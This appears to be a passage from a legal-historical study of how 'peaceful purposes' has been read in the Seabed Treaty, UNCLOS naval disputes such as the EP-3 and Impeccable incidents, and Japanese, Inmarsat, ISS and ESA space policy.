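The phrase that began the negotiations appears only in the treaty's preamble, which recognizes a common interest in exploring and using the seabed "for peaceful purposes". Dore writes of a peaceful purposes "requirement" that states could circumvent through gaps in the text, and reports that the Soviet Union and the non-aligned countries took the phrase to exclude all military activity. But, as in the Outer Space Treaty, the preamble imposes no duty, so even on their reading a military device on the seabed would conflict with a shared aim but would not break any rule the parties accepted. The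 preamble also calls the treaty "a step towards" excluding the seabed from the arms race, which suggests that the treaty did not itself exclude every military use.

Delegations that wanted a broader ban got a promise of further talks. The United Nations Seabed Committee's report for 1969 records that some delegations wanted to extend the ban to other military activities, and mentions a Swedish proposal for an additional article. The draft in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* shows that the promise was still in the preamble in April 1970. By the end of the year it had become Article V, which obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on further measures to prevent an arms race on the seabed, but they have not agreed on any.

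### Watching without touching

Article III lets any party verify what other parties do on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone by observing without interfering. If doubts remain, the two states must consult. If consultation does not resolve them, the state with doubts must notify the other parties, and those concerned must cooperate on whatever further procedures they can agree on, which may include inspection. As a last resort, a party can refer the matter to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. A state without deep-sea equipment can ask another party for help or use UN procedures.

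The Americans had proposed a right to "observe" and accepted "verify" only on condition that it meant no more than "observe." Leonard said publicly that the article implied no right of access to installations and no duty to disclose lawful activities. SOSUS, which the treaty did not ban, was therefore not open to inspection either.

An object with no identifiable owner has less protection from inspection. If inquiries among the parties do not establish which state is responsible, the inquiring state may inspect the object after inviting others in the region to take part. A government that hides its ownership therefore cannot refuse an inspection.

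Fisher had assured the Geneva committee that other naval powers would probably notice a working weapons installation. According to the intelligence estimate in Smith's memorandum, the United States could probably detect a large deployment under the open ocean before much of it was operational, but had a minimal chance of finding unattended nuclear mines. Fisher's answer was that nobody would violate the treaty for a single weapon. That assumption is reasonable for a superpower with thousands of warheads, but less so for a country that has only a few and wants to threaten one harbour.

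### What remained lawful

The treaty did not restrict the most important nuclear weapons in the sea, the missiles carried by submarines. Leonard said these submarines should be treated like any other ship, so they may pass over the seabed, anchor to it or rest on it. Listening arrays also remained lawful, as did mines, torpedoes and any other conventional weapons fixed to the bottom. Leonard added that the treaty was not meant to affect reactors or peaceful nuclear explosions, though other treaties might.

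The treaty probably bans nuclear-armed vehicles that can only crawl along the seabed. Dore argues that these may be lawful too, since they move and the ban seems to concern fixed objects. But the drafters deleted the word "fixed", and Leonard's exemption was for submarines and vehicles that can navigate in the water above the seabed. American diplomats had instructions to say, if asked, that the exemption did not cover vehicles that can travel only in contact with the bottom.

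Many members of the Geneva committee feared that a treaty banning only weapons of mass destruction would be taken as approval of conventional weapons on the seabed. A clause reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes would not have helped them much, given how the United States interpreted those words. They needed an explicit ban on conventional weapons, to which the United States did not consent.

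### Banning what nobody planned

American documents largely support the criticism that the superpowers gave up weapons they did not intend to build. In June 1968 the Pentagon agreed that the proposed ban would not prohibit any system in its current or projected plans (Nitze 1968, *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*). It also agreed that most fixed weapons on the seabed would cost more than missiles on land or in submarines. Submarines were also harder to find because they could move.

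Supporters replied that this was the right time to act. Foster told the 1968 meeting that it was usually much easier not to arm than to disarm, and Roshchin made the same argument in Geneva. Once a navy has paid for seabed missiles and trained crews to maintain them, it has new reasons to oppose a ban.

The Joint Chiefs' resistance is the best evidence that the option had some value. They accepted that no current programme was at stake but still warned of "grave harm", because they could not know what the United States might need in twenty years. By signing, the government gave up an option its own military wanted to keep, though it could still withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

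The treaty probably did not prevent a deployment in the 1970s, because cost and the success of missile submarines were already reasons against one. It did make a later change of mind harder. A government that wanted nuclear weapons on the deep seabed would have to withdraw publicly or risk discovery, and other governments could cite a clear rule against it. This was a modest gain, but the superpowers obtained it without settling what "peaceful" means.

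### Three reviews, then drones and sabotage

The parties reviewed the treaty in Geneva in 1977, 1983 and 1989. According to FAS, the first conference concluded that five years of operation had shown the treaty to be effective, the second called it an important arms control measure, and the third confirmed these results. These findings are weak evidence of whether the ban would hold if a party had a strong reason to break it, because none did, and few parties had the equipment to detect a violation. The third conference agreed that the next should not meet before 1996, and there has been no review conference since 1989.

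A fourth conference could discuss Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia announced in 2018. It is designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and in October 2025 President Putin said that Russia had tested it under reactor power. The reactor does not violate the treaty, which bans weapons rather than nuclear propulsion. The warhead does not violate it either while the drone is moving through the water, because the treaty does not restrict the water above the seabed.

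The difficult case is a drone that lies on the seabed for months, waiting for a signal. Its owner could cite Leonard's statement that vehicles able to navigate above the seabed may rest on it like submarines. But the drone would itself be a weapon rather than a ship carrying weapons, and while it waited it would work much like the nuclear mines that Leonard said the treaty prohibits. The argument that the treaty prohibits it is stronger, though the negotiators of 1969 did not discuss such a machine. Beyond the 12-mile zone, a seabed dock built specifically to store or launch the armed drones would clearly violate the treaty.

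The treaty does not cover sabotage. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic in September 2022, and ships' anchors have damaged several cables and another pipeline there since 2023. Conventional explosives are not weapons of mass destruction, and anchors are not weapons under the treaty, so a victim has to rely on the UN Charter and the law of the sea.

The Soviet draft of March 1969 might have covered, as an object of a military nature, an explosive charge that a navy left on a pipeline. The draft would not have covered the anchors, and it would have banned the military sensors that could help catch whoever was responsible.

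## Navies and the law of the sea, 1973–2026

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea began in December 1973, when the Seabed Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons had been in force for a year and a half. The conference had to settle how far from shore a coastal state's rights extend, and who may sail, fish, mine and do research in the rest of the sea. The convention it adopted in 1982, UNCLOS, now has about 170 parties. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts as customary law most of the convention's rules on using the sea.

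Article 88 of UNCLOS reserves the high seas, which lie beyond every country's zones, "for peaceful purposes". Article 58 applies this rule in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ) as far as it is compatible with the zone's other rules. Article 141 opens the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction to all states "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Article 240 requires all marine scientific research to be exclusively for peaceful purposes. Under Article 246, coastal states should normally consent to marine scientific research in their EEZs if it is peaceful and meant to increase scientific knowledge. Some of these articles use "reserved" and others "exclusively", but Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho find no difference in meaning, either in ordinary usage or in the negotiations.

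### The debate of April 1976

The conference held a special debate on the peaceful uses of the ocean in April 1976. The United Nations' *67th Plenary meeting* (1976) records Ecuador's case there for demilitarization. Madagascar's delegate, Rabetafika, agreed that this was the ideal but called it "scarcely realistic". He suggested that the conference instead discuss a ban on naval manoeuvres and missile tests in international waters, and limits on the passage of warships carrying nuclear weapons.

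The American delegate, Learson, repeated the position his government had taken on the seabed in 1968, and warned that trying to negotiate specific military limits at this conference could quickly end the talks. The Soviet Union also wanted to leave the subject to disarmament talks. By 1976 it had a large ocean-going fleet, which is probably why it did not propose for the water what it had proposed for the seabed in 1969.

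Developing countries did not all want demilitarization either. Cuba's delegate asked how the conference would classify the weapons that had reached Vietnam by sea, and pointed out that countries fighting for independence could receive help only that way. At the next meeting, the Philippines accepted that the law should not prohibit all military activity on the high seas. In the United Nations' *68th Plenary meeting* (1976), Iran's delegate, Bavand, described three views of "peaceful purposes" among the delegations. The first excluded all military activities, the second excluded only those with an offensive purpose, and the third allowed those consistent with the UN Charter and other international law. The second and third views are both versions of the non-aggressive reading.

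China's delegate, Lai Ya-li, challenged the Soviet Union to promise not to hold manoeuvres in other countries' economic zones and to stop spying "under the name of scientific research". The conference president answered that the purpose of the debate was not to make particular countries take on obligations. China still objects to foreign manoeuvres and surveys in its own zone, although it now has a large navy and survey fleet.

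### What Article 301 settles

The conference adopted Article 301, which repeats the UN Charter's rule on the use of force, rather than a ban on military activity. Sun (2025), in *Military Activities*, takes this article to define "peaceful purposes". On that reading, a military activity consistent with the Charter is not unlawful merely because it is military.

The rest of the convention supports this reading. Several articles give warships immunity from the jurisdiction of other states, which would make little sense if their ordinary operations were unlawful. Article 19 lists weapons exercises, launching aircraft and collecting intelligence among the acts forbidden to foreign ships passing through the territorial sea, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles where the coastal state is sovereign. The drafters would not have needed that list if Article 88 had already banned such acts on the high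 seas and in EEZs.

The UN Secretary-General also concluded, in a 1985 report, that the convention does not prohibit military activities consistent with the Charter, in particular with Articles 2(4) and 51. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho quote the report from a later commentary. It does not bind governments, but it appeared only three years after the conference ended, before most of the later restrictions on foreign navies.

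One objection is that Article 301 does not expressly define "peaceful". It applies to everything states do under the convention, including in the territorial sea, so it could be an additional rule rather than an explanation of Article 88. Cape Verde's declaration on signing the convention excludes "any non-peaceful use" of the EEZ without the coastal state's consent, such as weapons exercises, and separately excludes the threat or use of force. The objection has some merit for the EEZ, where the convention gives the coastal state special rights. On the high seas, accepting the objection would make routine naval training a breach, a position few governments have taken since 1982.

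Article 301 has some practical effect even on the narrow reading. In June 2000 the Surinamese navy ordered a drilling rig working under a licence from Guyana to leave disputed waters or face unspecified consequences. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal under the convention ruled that the order was an unlawful threat of force, because it seemed closer to a threat of military action than to law enforcement. On this approach, a navy can break the rule on peaceful use by sending a radio message. Sun thinks the tribunal set the threshold too low, and would have treated the order as law enforcement that went beyond what was reasonable and necessary.

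### Manoeuvres in another country's zone

EEZs cover more than a third of the ocean, including most coastal waters where navies want to train or gather intelligence. Article 56 gives the coastal state sovereign rights over natural resources there, and jurisdiction over artificial islands, marine research and environmental protection. Article 58 preserves every state's freedom of navigation and overflight, and "other internationally lawful uses of the sea related to these freedoms". Neither article mentions military exercises.

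When Brazil signed the convention in 1982, it declared that other states may not carry out military exercises or manoeuvres in the EEZ without the coastal state's consent, "in particular those that imply the use of weapons or explosives". India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Thailand, Uruguay and Ecuador take similar positions, as did Malaysia in its 1996 declaration (quoted in the New Straits Times, 2017). Germany replied in its own declaration that a coastal state's rights in the zone do not include a right to authorize manoeuvres or even to be notified of them. Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made similar statements. Article 310 allows declarations only if they do not change the convention's legal effect. Objecting governments relied on this limit, according to UNCLOS Debate, an online collection of arguments about the convention.

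The coastal states make different legal arguments. Cape Verde classifies weapons exercises as non-peaceful, which is a broad reading of Article 88. Brazil relies on Article 301 and so accepts the narrow reading, but treats foreign manoeuvres off its coast as a possible threat of force. The International Court of Justice weakened that argument in 1986. Nicaragua had complained about American manoeuvres near its borders, and the court was not satisfied that, in the circumstances, they were a threat or use of force. Rehearsing an invasion during a crisis might still be a threat of force.

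Other coastal states say that the convention does not allocate the right to hold manoeuvres. Under Article 59, conflicts over unallocated rights should be resolved "on the basis of equity" and in light of all the relevant circumstances, including the importance of the interests to both parties and to the international community. The article gives neither side priority in advance, so it cannot support a general requirement of consent.

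Supporters of the naval powers rely on how negotiators changed Article 58. A 1975 draft protected other lawful uses "related to navigation and communication". A later group led by Jorge Castañeda of Mexico and Helge Vindenes of Norway changed this to uses related to the freedoms, "such as those associated with the operation of ships". Naval exercises fit that phrase, since warships have always trained at sea. Tommy Koh, who presided over the end of the conference, later said the text did not clearly state whether military activities were lawful in a foreign EEZ. But he remembered a "general understanding" that it would permit them, and disagreed with Brazil. Koh was well placed to know, but his recollection is weaker evidence than an explicit article would have been.

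State practice since then has not produced agreement. Sun counts at least thirty coastal states that restrict foreign warships, military aircraft or military devices in the EEZ for security reasons, and eleven states that have formally objected to bans on unauthorized military activity. The United States also sends ships to carry out the activities that a coastal state claims to prohibit, and has challenged states including Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Pakistan and Venezuela in this way. Chile, Nicaragua, Liberia and Somalia, however, have withdrawn sweeping 200-mile claims to bring their laws into line with the convention. Each side has protested for forty years, so neither can claim that the other has accepted its reading.

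The naval powers have the better argument about the text, because the convention gives coastal states no general jurisdiction over security in the EEZ. Their argument is weaker for live firing, which can close an area to fishing boats and damage what the coastal state controls.

### Due regard

The convention handles such conflicts mainly through the duty of due regard. Article 87 requires states using the high seas to have "due regard for the interests of other States". In the EEZ, foreign navies must have due regard for the coastal state's rights under Article 58, and the coastal state must have due regard for the freedoms of other states under Article 56.

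Whether an activity breaches the duty of due regard depends on whether it interferes with other uses of the sea, not on whether it is military. A navy that fires missiles across a busy fishing ground or close to a working oil platform would probably breach the duty, while the same exercise in an empty part of the EEZ probably would not. Sun suggests giving notice of the time and place of an exercise, and consulting the coastal state if its rights are at risk. The duty also limits the coastal state, which cannot close a shipping route through its EEZ for long periods to train its own fleet.

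States have not agreed on criteria for measuring due regard, so each case is open to argument. For a government that fears attack, the duty also protects the wrong interests. It covers the rights that the convention grants, such as rights to fish and oil, but these do not include a right to be free from observation. A foreign ship that listens to coastal radar from 50 miles offshore harms the coastal state's security but may not affect its resources.

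Equipment on the seabed raises a similar problem. Article 60 gives the coastal state control over installations and structures in its EEZ that serve economic purposes or may interfere with its rights there. A listening device that tracks submarines usually does neither. Sun concludes that foreign states may arguably place such devices in an EEZ, but that putting weapons there in peacetime is hard to reconcile with peaceful purposes except in legitimate self-defence. India and Mexico have claimed a right to inspect, remove or destroy foreign military devices on their continental shelves, the offshore seabed whose resources they control.

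### Research or military survey

Coastal states have a firmer legal basis for objecting when a foreign ship does research, because Article 246 requires their consent. But UNCLOS does not define marine scientific research. A survey ship may measure depth, currents, temperature and the shape of the seabed. Oceanographers want this data, and navies need it to hide their own submarines and find those of other countries.

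The United States distinguishes military surveys from marine scientific research by their purpose. Its navy defines a military survey as the collection of marine data for military purposes, normally without making the data public, and maintains that such surveys do not need the coastal state's consent. China and India regard military hydrographic surveys, which map the seabed and the water above it, as research under the coastal state's control. India applied this view in 2004 when it challenged the American survey ship *Bowditch* in India's exclusive economic zone, arguing that the data could help in submarine warfare.

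Oddly, the American position requires a university that intends to publish its measurements to ask the coastal state for permission, but not a navy that takes the same measurements and keeps them secret. The "exclusively peaceful" condition in Article 240 does not help the coastal state either, because if "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", a secret naval survey is peaceful too. Still, the American distinction between research and surveying has some basis in the text. The articles on ships' passage refer separately to "research" and "survey activities", which suggests that the drafters did not think them identical.

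Sun takes a middle position, treating surveys in general as applied research that the coastal state may regulate, but also holding that any state may carry out military surveys that do not interfere with the coastal state's sovereign rights. These views are hard to reconcile, because a coastal state can regulate research whether or not it interferes with those rights. The difficulty arises because the convention requires consent for research but does not define research. In practice, the coastal state can rarely see what a naval ship's instruments are recording, so it usually cannot tell whether the ship is doing research.

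### The EP-3 and the *Impeccable*

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided about 70 nautical miles southeast of Hainan, an island with major Chinese naval and air bases. The collision killed the Chinese pilot, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan. China held the American crew of 24 for eleven days.

China argued that collecting intelligence for possible hostile use went far beyond the freedom of overflight and abused it. It said the flight was not for peaceful purposes, ignored the duty of due regard and infringed Chinese sovereignty. The United States replied that it had been carrying out a traditional military activity over international waters, with due regard for China's rights.

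China's argument about sovereignty was the weakest, because a coastal state has none in the airspace above its EEZ. Its argument about peaceful purposes depended on the broad reading, or on showing that the flight itself was a threat of force. An unarmed aircraft recording signals is poor evidence of such a threat, though the state being watched may fear how the other state will use the recordings. Sun considers China's case too weak to justify excluding such aircraft, and adds that China has since increased its own surveillance, including of American missile defence tests off Alaska in 2017 and 2021. Due regard also includes flying safely, but that concerned how the two pilots manoeuvred rather than whether the EP-3 could be there.

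On 8 March 2009, about 75 miles south of Hainan, five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed American ship that tows sonar equipment to detect submarines, and forced it to stop work and leave. Because the ship was operating in the water, China could cite the rules on research. It accused the ship of gathering data in violation of Chinese and international law. The United States formally complained that the Chinese vessels had behaved recklessly and unlawfully.

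China's argument that the *Impeccable* was doing research fails if the ship was only tracking submarines, because that is collecting intelligence about another navy rather than studying the sea. The argument is stronger if the ship was also recording how sound travels through those waters. China might also object to the ship's use of powerful sonar, which can disorient or injure whales, because a coastal state has rights over the living resources of its zone. But China would have to show actual interference with those rights, and even a good claim would not entitle it to block a ship that has immunity. A coastal state may ask such a ship to leave and hold the ship's government responsible for damage.

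Neither government took these disputes to court. They had agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on military safety at sea, and they held special meetings under that agreement after the EP-3 collision. In 2014 they added memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. These arrangements can prevent a collision without either government changing its view of the law, but they did not end the confrontations.

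### Survey ships in 2026

The closest recent parallel to the EP-3 came in June 2026. *Beijing detects suspected Japanese spy jets near Taiwan* (Zhang, 2026) describes two suspected Japanese electronic reconnaissance aircraft, one in coast guard colours. A Chinese military analyst said they had come to "snoop around" and observe Chinese vessels. Later that month, Japanese military aircraft flew over the Chinese research ship *Xiangyanghong 22* as it surveyed waters east of Taiwan. *Footage obtained by Global Times shows Chinese mainland research vessel countering interference* (Hu, 2026), a Chinese state media report, calls this harassment.

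In its disputes with China, the Philippines now often wants a Chinese ship to leave. The Star's *Beijing slams ‘harassment’ after Manila challenges research ship near Batanes* (2026) reports one such case from early October. The Philippines accused the *Jia Hai Ke 7* of loitering near its northernmost islands, and China called the challenge harassment. In such cases, the Philippines usually objects that it did not give consent. The Maritime Executive's *Philippine Coast Guard "Chases Off" Unauthorized Chinese Research Operation* describes the coast guard driving away a Chinese vessel that it accused of unauthorized research.

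In the latest case, a Philippine Coast Guard vessel approached the Chinese research ship *Tansuo 2* while the ship was surveying east of the Dongsha (Pratas) Islands. A Chinese coast guard ship intervened, according to *Philippines conducts illegal law-enforcement within China's jurisdictional zone* (2026), published on 7 December by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese authorities said the Philippines had no right to enforce its law there because the survey took place within 200 nautical miles of Taiwan and Dongsha, in waters under Chinese jurisdiction.

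China defended the *Tansuo 2* by claiming that the ship was in China's own EEZ. It did not adopt the American view that countries may survey freely in another country's EEZ, so it can still object to foreign surveys off Hainan. The dispute is therefore mainly about whose waters these are, which depends partly on the status of Taiwan and Dongsha, and a ruling on the meaning of "peaceful purposes" would not resolve it.

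### Keeping military disputes out of court

Article 298 lets parties exclude "disputes concerning military activities" from the convention's compulsory dispute settlement. The exclusion covers government vessels and aircraft on non-commercial service as well as warships. Sun reports that 24 states, including China and Russia, had used it by 2024. Courts have therefore never decided whether "peaceful purposes" permits surveillance or manoeuvres in a foreign EEZ, but they have had to decide when an activity is military enough to be outside their jurisdiction.

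The Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea in 2013. China refused to take part, and in 2006 it had excluded military disputes from such cases. In its July 2016 award, the tribunal declined to rule on the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese government vessels had tried to stop supplies from reaching Philippine marines on a grounded warship. The tribunal called this a "quintessentially military situation", with the armed and paramilitary forces of two countries facing each other.

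The tribunal did rule on China's artificial islands. Their runways and harbours had obvious military uses, but China had repeatedly said that the construction was for civilian purposes. The tribunal would not call an activity military when the government responsible for it denied that it was. It found that China had built on Mischief Reef, which lies in the Philippines' EEZ, without Philippine permission, and had severely damaged the marine environment. China rejected the award. China might have escaped those findings by describing the islands as military bases, but that would have contradicted its public assurance that it did not intend to militarize them.

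The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a permanent court in Hamburg, took up the question in 2019. In November 2018 the Russian coast guard had blocked three Ukrainian naval vessels from passing through the Kerch Strait into the Sea of Azov, then fired on the vessels and seized them with their 24 crew members. Russia argued that this was a military activity. The tribunal said that the answer depends on "an objective evaluation of the nature of the activities", in light of the circumstances, and that neither the type of ship nor a government's own description settles it.

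The tribunal looked at the facts of the incident. The dispute was about passage through a strait, and naval ships often pass through straits without doing anything military. Russia had used force to stop and arrest the vessels and had then prosecuted the sailors under its criminal law, which resembled policing more than combat. The tribunal ordered Russia to release the ships and crew. Because the order was provisional, the tribunal needed to find only that a later tribunal would probably have jurisdiction. In 2022 the tribunal hearing the full case accepted more of Russia's argument. It held that some of the events of that day were military activities outside its jurisdiction, but that Russia's treatment of the ships and sailors after the arrest was not.

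A separate arbitral tribunal ruled in February 2020 on Ukraine's complaints about fishing, gas and navigation around Crimea. Russia argued that the whole dispute concerned military activities because it arose from the events of 2014, when Russian forces took control of the peninsula. The tribunal held that a background armed conflict does not bring a dispute within the exclusion unless the specific acts complained of are themselves military. But it declined to decide any claim that depended on who has sovereignty over Crimea, which removed much of Ukraine's case.

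The 2016 award gave more weight to a government's own words than the 2019 order did, but the two are compatible. Both tribunals were wary of letting a government describe the same conduct as civilian in public and military in court. Their approach conflicts with the American position that each state alone decides which of its acts are military. The tribunals' approach would also leave the *Impeccable* case largely outside the courts' jurisdiction, because both sides agreed that the ship was gathering intelligence for a navy.

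### Warships and the biodiversity agreement

The newest treaty under UNCLOS, the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, entered into force in January 2026. It provides for protected areas on the high seas and for environmental assessments of activities that may cause serious harm there. Article 4 exempts warships, military aircraft and naval auxiliaries (support ships). A protected area therefore cannot directly stop a submarine exercise, and the agreement does not require a navy to assess the effect of its sonar. Governments need only ensure that exempt vessels act consistently with the agreement as far as is "reasonable and practicable", without impairing the vessels' operations. UNCLOS already has a similar exemption from its own environmental rules.

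The agreement also contains a peaceful purposes clause in Article 11, which requires activities involving marine genetic resources, such as collecting deep-sea microbes for drug research, to be exclusively peaceful. But Article 10 exempts military activities from the part of the agreement that contains this clause, so a defence laboratory that collects the microbes for a military programme need not argue that its work is peaceful.

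## Japan and the space organizations redefine peaceful use, 1969–2026

Governments that disagree about "peaceful purposes" at sea have mostly kept their positions since 1982. In space, Japan, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the satellite operator Inmarsat moved from a stricter reading of the phrase to a looser one without changing a treaty. The partners in the International Space Station could not agree on a reading, so they let each apply its own.

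### Japan's rule and its first exception

In 1969 the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, unanimously resolved to limit the country's space development to peaceful purposes. The resolution went further than the Outer Space Treaty, whose peaceful purposes clause does not apply in orbit. The Tokyo research institute RIPS (2018) links Japan's restraint to its pacifist constitution, which officials read as ruling out the use of space for security. Governments followed the resolution for almost forty years, although it was not a statute.

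On 6 February 1985 the government explained the resolution to the lower house's budget committee. According to ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy*, the government took "peaceful" to mean "non-military", so the defence agency could not develop its own satellites. But the armed forces could use general satellites such as Inmarsat and Intelsat, which served civilian customers too. The government also let the navy receive signals from American naval satellites, because those satellites did much the same job as commercial ones.

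This reasoning became known as the generalization principle. Under it, equipment in ordinary civilian use does not become military when a soldier uses it. The principle is sensible for a telephone line, but it is an unstable limit on armed forces because ordinary equipment keeps improving. In 1985 no company sold satellite images sharp enough to pick out a vehicle. By 2000 one company was selling images that showed objects about a metre across, so the principle allowed much more than before, although the Diet had not voted on it again.

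### Inmarsat in wartime

States set up Inmarsat in 1979 to improve communications with ships, especially distress calls. Its convention, republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), requires the organization to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes".

The drafters could have written "non-military" if they had all wanted it. The 1973 agreement for Intelsat, which carried international telephone and television traffic, had excluded "military purposes" from certain specialized services. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses"*, points out that this exclusion did not cover Intelsat's ordinary public service. That service carried military calls, which in practice could not be distinguished from the rest.

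Inmarsat's lawyers had to decide how its own, vaguer peaceful purposes clause applied to a warship with a terminal on board. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (1995), by Auckenthaler, then Inmarsat's general counsel, describes two successive answers. At first, a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress, safety and humanitarian calls. By 1995 Inmarsat also accepted use by peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the auspices of the UN Security Council, even while they were fighting.

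The new interpretation of peaceful use probably followed existing military practice. Petras (2001), in *The Convergence of U.S. Military and Commercial Space Activities*, records that American and coalition forces used Inmarsat in the 1991 Gulf War, and that UN peacekeepers later used it in Somalia, Bosnia and Croatia. In 1995, Auckenthaler still described the change as recent.

Neither of Inmarsat's rules matches the usual readings of "peaceful". The non-military reading would have kept navies off the system. The non-aggressive reading would have let a frigate defending its country against invasion use the system freely, but Inmarsat's new rule required Security Council backing. Gantt suggests that naval use points to the non-aggressive reading, but a warship's peacetime calls fit Inmarsat's original rule just as well. That rule was also fairly easy to apply, because an operator can learn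 from the news that a country is at war but cannot judge the purpose of each call.

Reinterpreting the convention was also much quicker than amending it. Two-thirds of the member states had to ratify an amendment, and the telecommunications operators of those states had to hold two-thirds of the investment. One set of amendments, on land vehicles, had been pending for more than six years. Auckenthaler covers the new reading of "peaceful" in one paragraph and mentions no objection from any of the 79 member states.

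### A space station with several definitions

In January 1984 President Reagan announced that the United States would build a permanently crewed space station and invited allies to join. An early American statement, reproduced on the document archive The Black Vault, described a civil, NASA-funded station and reported that the Defense Department had no requirement for one. But it added that national security users could pay to use the station like anyone else, as long as their activities were peaceful and "non-aggressive".

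Canada, Japan and the European partners relied on the assurance that the space station was civil, and had won support at home for the expensive project by presenting it as civil and peaceful. In late 1986 the United States reversed its position and insisted on access for the Defense Department. Many suspected that the Pentagon wanted the station for research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, and the partners feared losing support at home. The demand almost broke up the negotiations, according to *Military Use of the International Space Station*, a 1989 thesis by Spradling, a US Air Force lawyer.

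In 1988 the two sides put their disagreement on record. The chief American negotiator, whom Petras quotes, claimed a right to use the American parts of the station and the American share of its resources "for national security purposes". The negotiator also said that the United States alone would decide whether the agreement allowed a particular use. The European governments answered that "peaceful purposes" meant civil, non-military projects. They said that for the parts Europe supplied, they would follow Article II of ESA's 1975 convention, under which the agency promotes space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes".

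The partners could still sign an agreement because nobody owned the whole space station. As Gantt explains, each partner supplies its own modules and keeps jurisdiction over them. The agreement of September 1988 therefore let each partner decide whether a proposed use of its own modules was peaceful. The 1998 agreement that brought in Russia, published on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl (1998), kept this rule in Article 9. The same article stops a partner from using that judgment to cut others off from shared resources such as electricity.

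Suppose the US Air Force wants to test a missile-tracking sensor. It can run the test in the American laboratory if the US government considers the test peaceful, and Europe cannot object to the electricity the test uses. To run the same test in the European laboratory, it needs Europe to agree that the test is peaceful.

International tribunals have not accepted the similar American claim about military activities at sea, but the station partners agreed in writing that each would decide whether a use of its own modules is peaceful. This arrangement is weak because a partner has little reason to rule against itself. It also protected the stricter governments, however, because a single definition acceptable to the United States would have allowed American military work in the European module. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction still applies in every module, whatever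 its owner decides.

The Defense Department has since flown technology experiments on the station, but the station did not become the missile defence laboratory the partners had feared. Petras writes that no state has formally protested against the American reading of "peaceful" in space. That suggests more agreement than there was, since Hungary and India criticized the reading in 1966 and the European governments recorded a contrary one in 1988.

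### Japan after the North Korean launch

On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a Taepodong rocket over Japan. Within months the Japanese government decided to build its own intelligence satellites. It put them under the Cabinet rather than the defence agency, and gave them civilian work such as surveying damage after disasters.

The generalization principle, which had given the armed forces access to commercial satellites, now limited what the government could build. Under it, Japan's first intelligence satellites, launched in 2003, could not outperform satellites in general use. A 2006 document quoted in *Buying Policy*, a Japanese investigative series by Tansa, called the 1969 resolution an "obstacle" and said the satellites might not have reached their full potential.

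The Space Review attributes the next change to North Korea's missile launches into the Sea of Japan in 2006 and China's anti-satellite weapon test in 2007. The space industry also had an interest in the change, because it depended heavily on government orders and the resolution had closed the defence market to it.

The Diet passed the Basic Space Law in May 2008. According to NTI's *Japan's Space Law Revision*, one article of the draft required space activity to comply with the Outer Space Treaty and the spirit of the constitution's peaceful principle, and another required the government to promote space use that contributed to national and international security. Supporters said this would allow military use for strictly defensive purposes, replacing a "non-military" policy with a "non-aggressive" one.

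The law did not change the treaty or the constitution. If the treaty had banned defence satellites, a Japanese statute could not have made them lawful. The Diet required compliance with the treaty but allowed such satellites, in effect treating the old limit as a Japanese choice rather than an international duty. The change is therefore weak evidence of what "peaceful" means in the treaty. But Japan could no longer be cited as the best example of a major spacefaring country that followed the stricter reading.

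Critics objected to the bill's contents and to how quickly it advanced. The Japan Times' *Misguided use of space* (2008) regretted that a lower house committee had approved the bill the same day it arrived, after a few hours. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Limiting the military application of the Basic Space Law* (2008) called for close monitoring of how the government carried out the law. In Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use*, Sunao Tsuboi, a leader of the atomic bomb survivors, made the best legal point, that the definition of "nonaggression" was vague. The bill passed despite the objections because the two governing parties and the largest opposition party had sponsored it together.

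*Transformation of Japanese Space Policy*, a critical history, argues that military activity in the space programme had contradicted the peaceful principle for two decades before 2008. The exception of 1985 supports that view. The 2008 law still made a practical difference, because it allowed Japan to build satellites for its own forces. Japan launched the first communications satellite for its defence ministry in January 2017.

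### A defence mandate for ESA

ESA's members have never amended the words "exclusively peaceful purposes" in Article II. ESA took on security work gradually, mostly through projects with the European Union. Copernicus, an Earth observation programme, began in 1998 and was soon called "Global Monitoring for Environment and Security". ESA also helped to develop Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which has an encrypted service that armed forces can use. Both are civilian systems with some military users, much like the satellites that Japan let its forces use in 1985.

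In 2025 ESA's member states went further and funded work explicitly meant for defence. In June the agency's council passed a resolution preparing a programme called European Resilience from Space. ESA (2025) said the programme was for "resilience and security" and would begin with frequent, detailed images of the Earth. Ministers meeting in Bremen on 26 and 27 November approved €1.35 billion for it over three years, about 6 per cent of ESA's new funding. *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that this was the agency's first initiative to support defence programmes.

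ESA called the decision a "historic change" and a clear mandate to use space applications for "non-aggressive defence purposes". The first funds will pay for pooling satellite images and building a network to fill the gaps. The member states kept subscriptions open into 2026 so that governments could fit the programme into their budgets.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made European governments more willing to pay for defence, and they wanted to depend less on American satellites. ESA also had a financial interest, because governments could spend their new defence money on national projects rather than through ESA. The Space Review reports an appeal at the Bremen meeting for countries to invest more through ESA rather than only at home.

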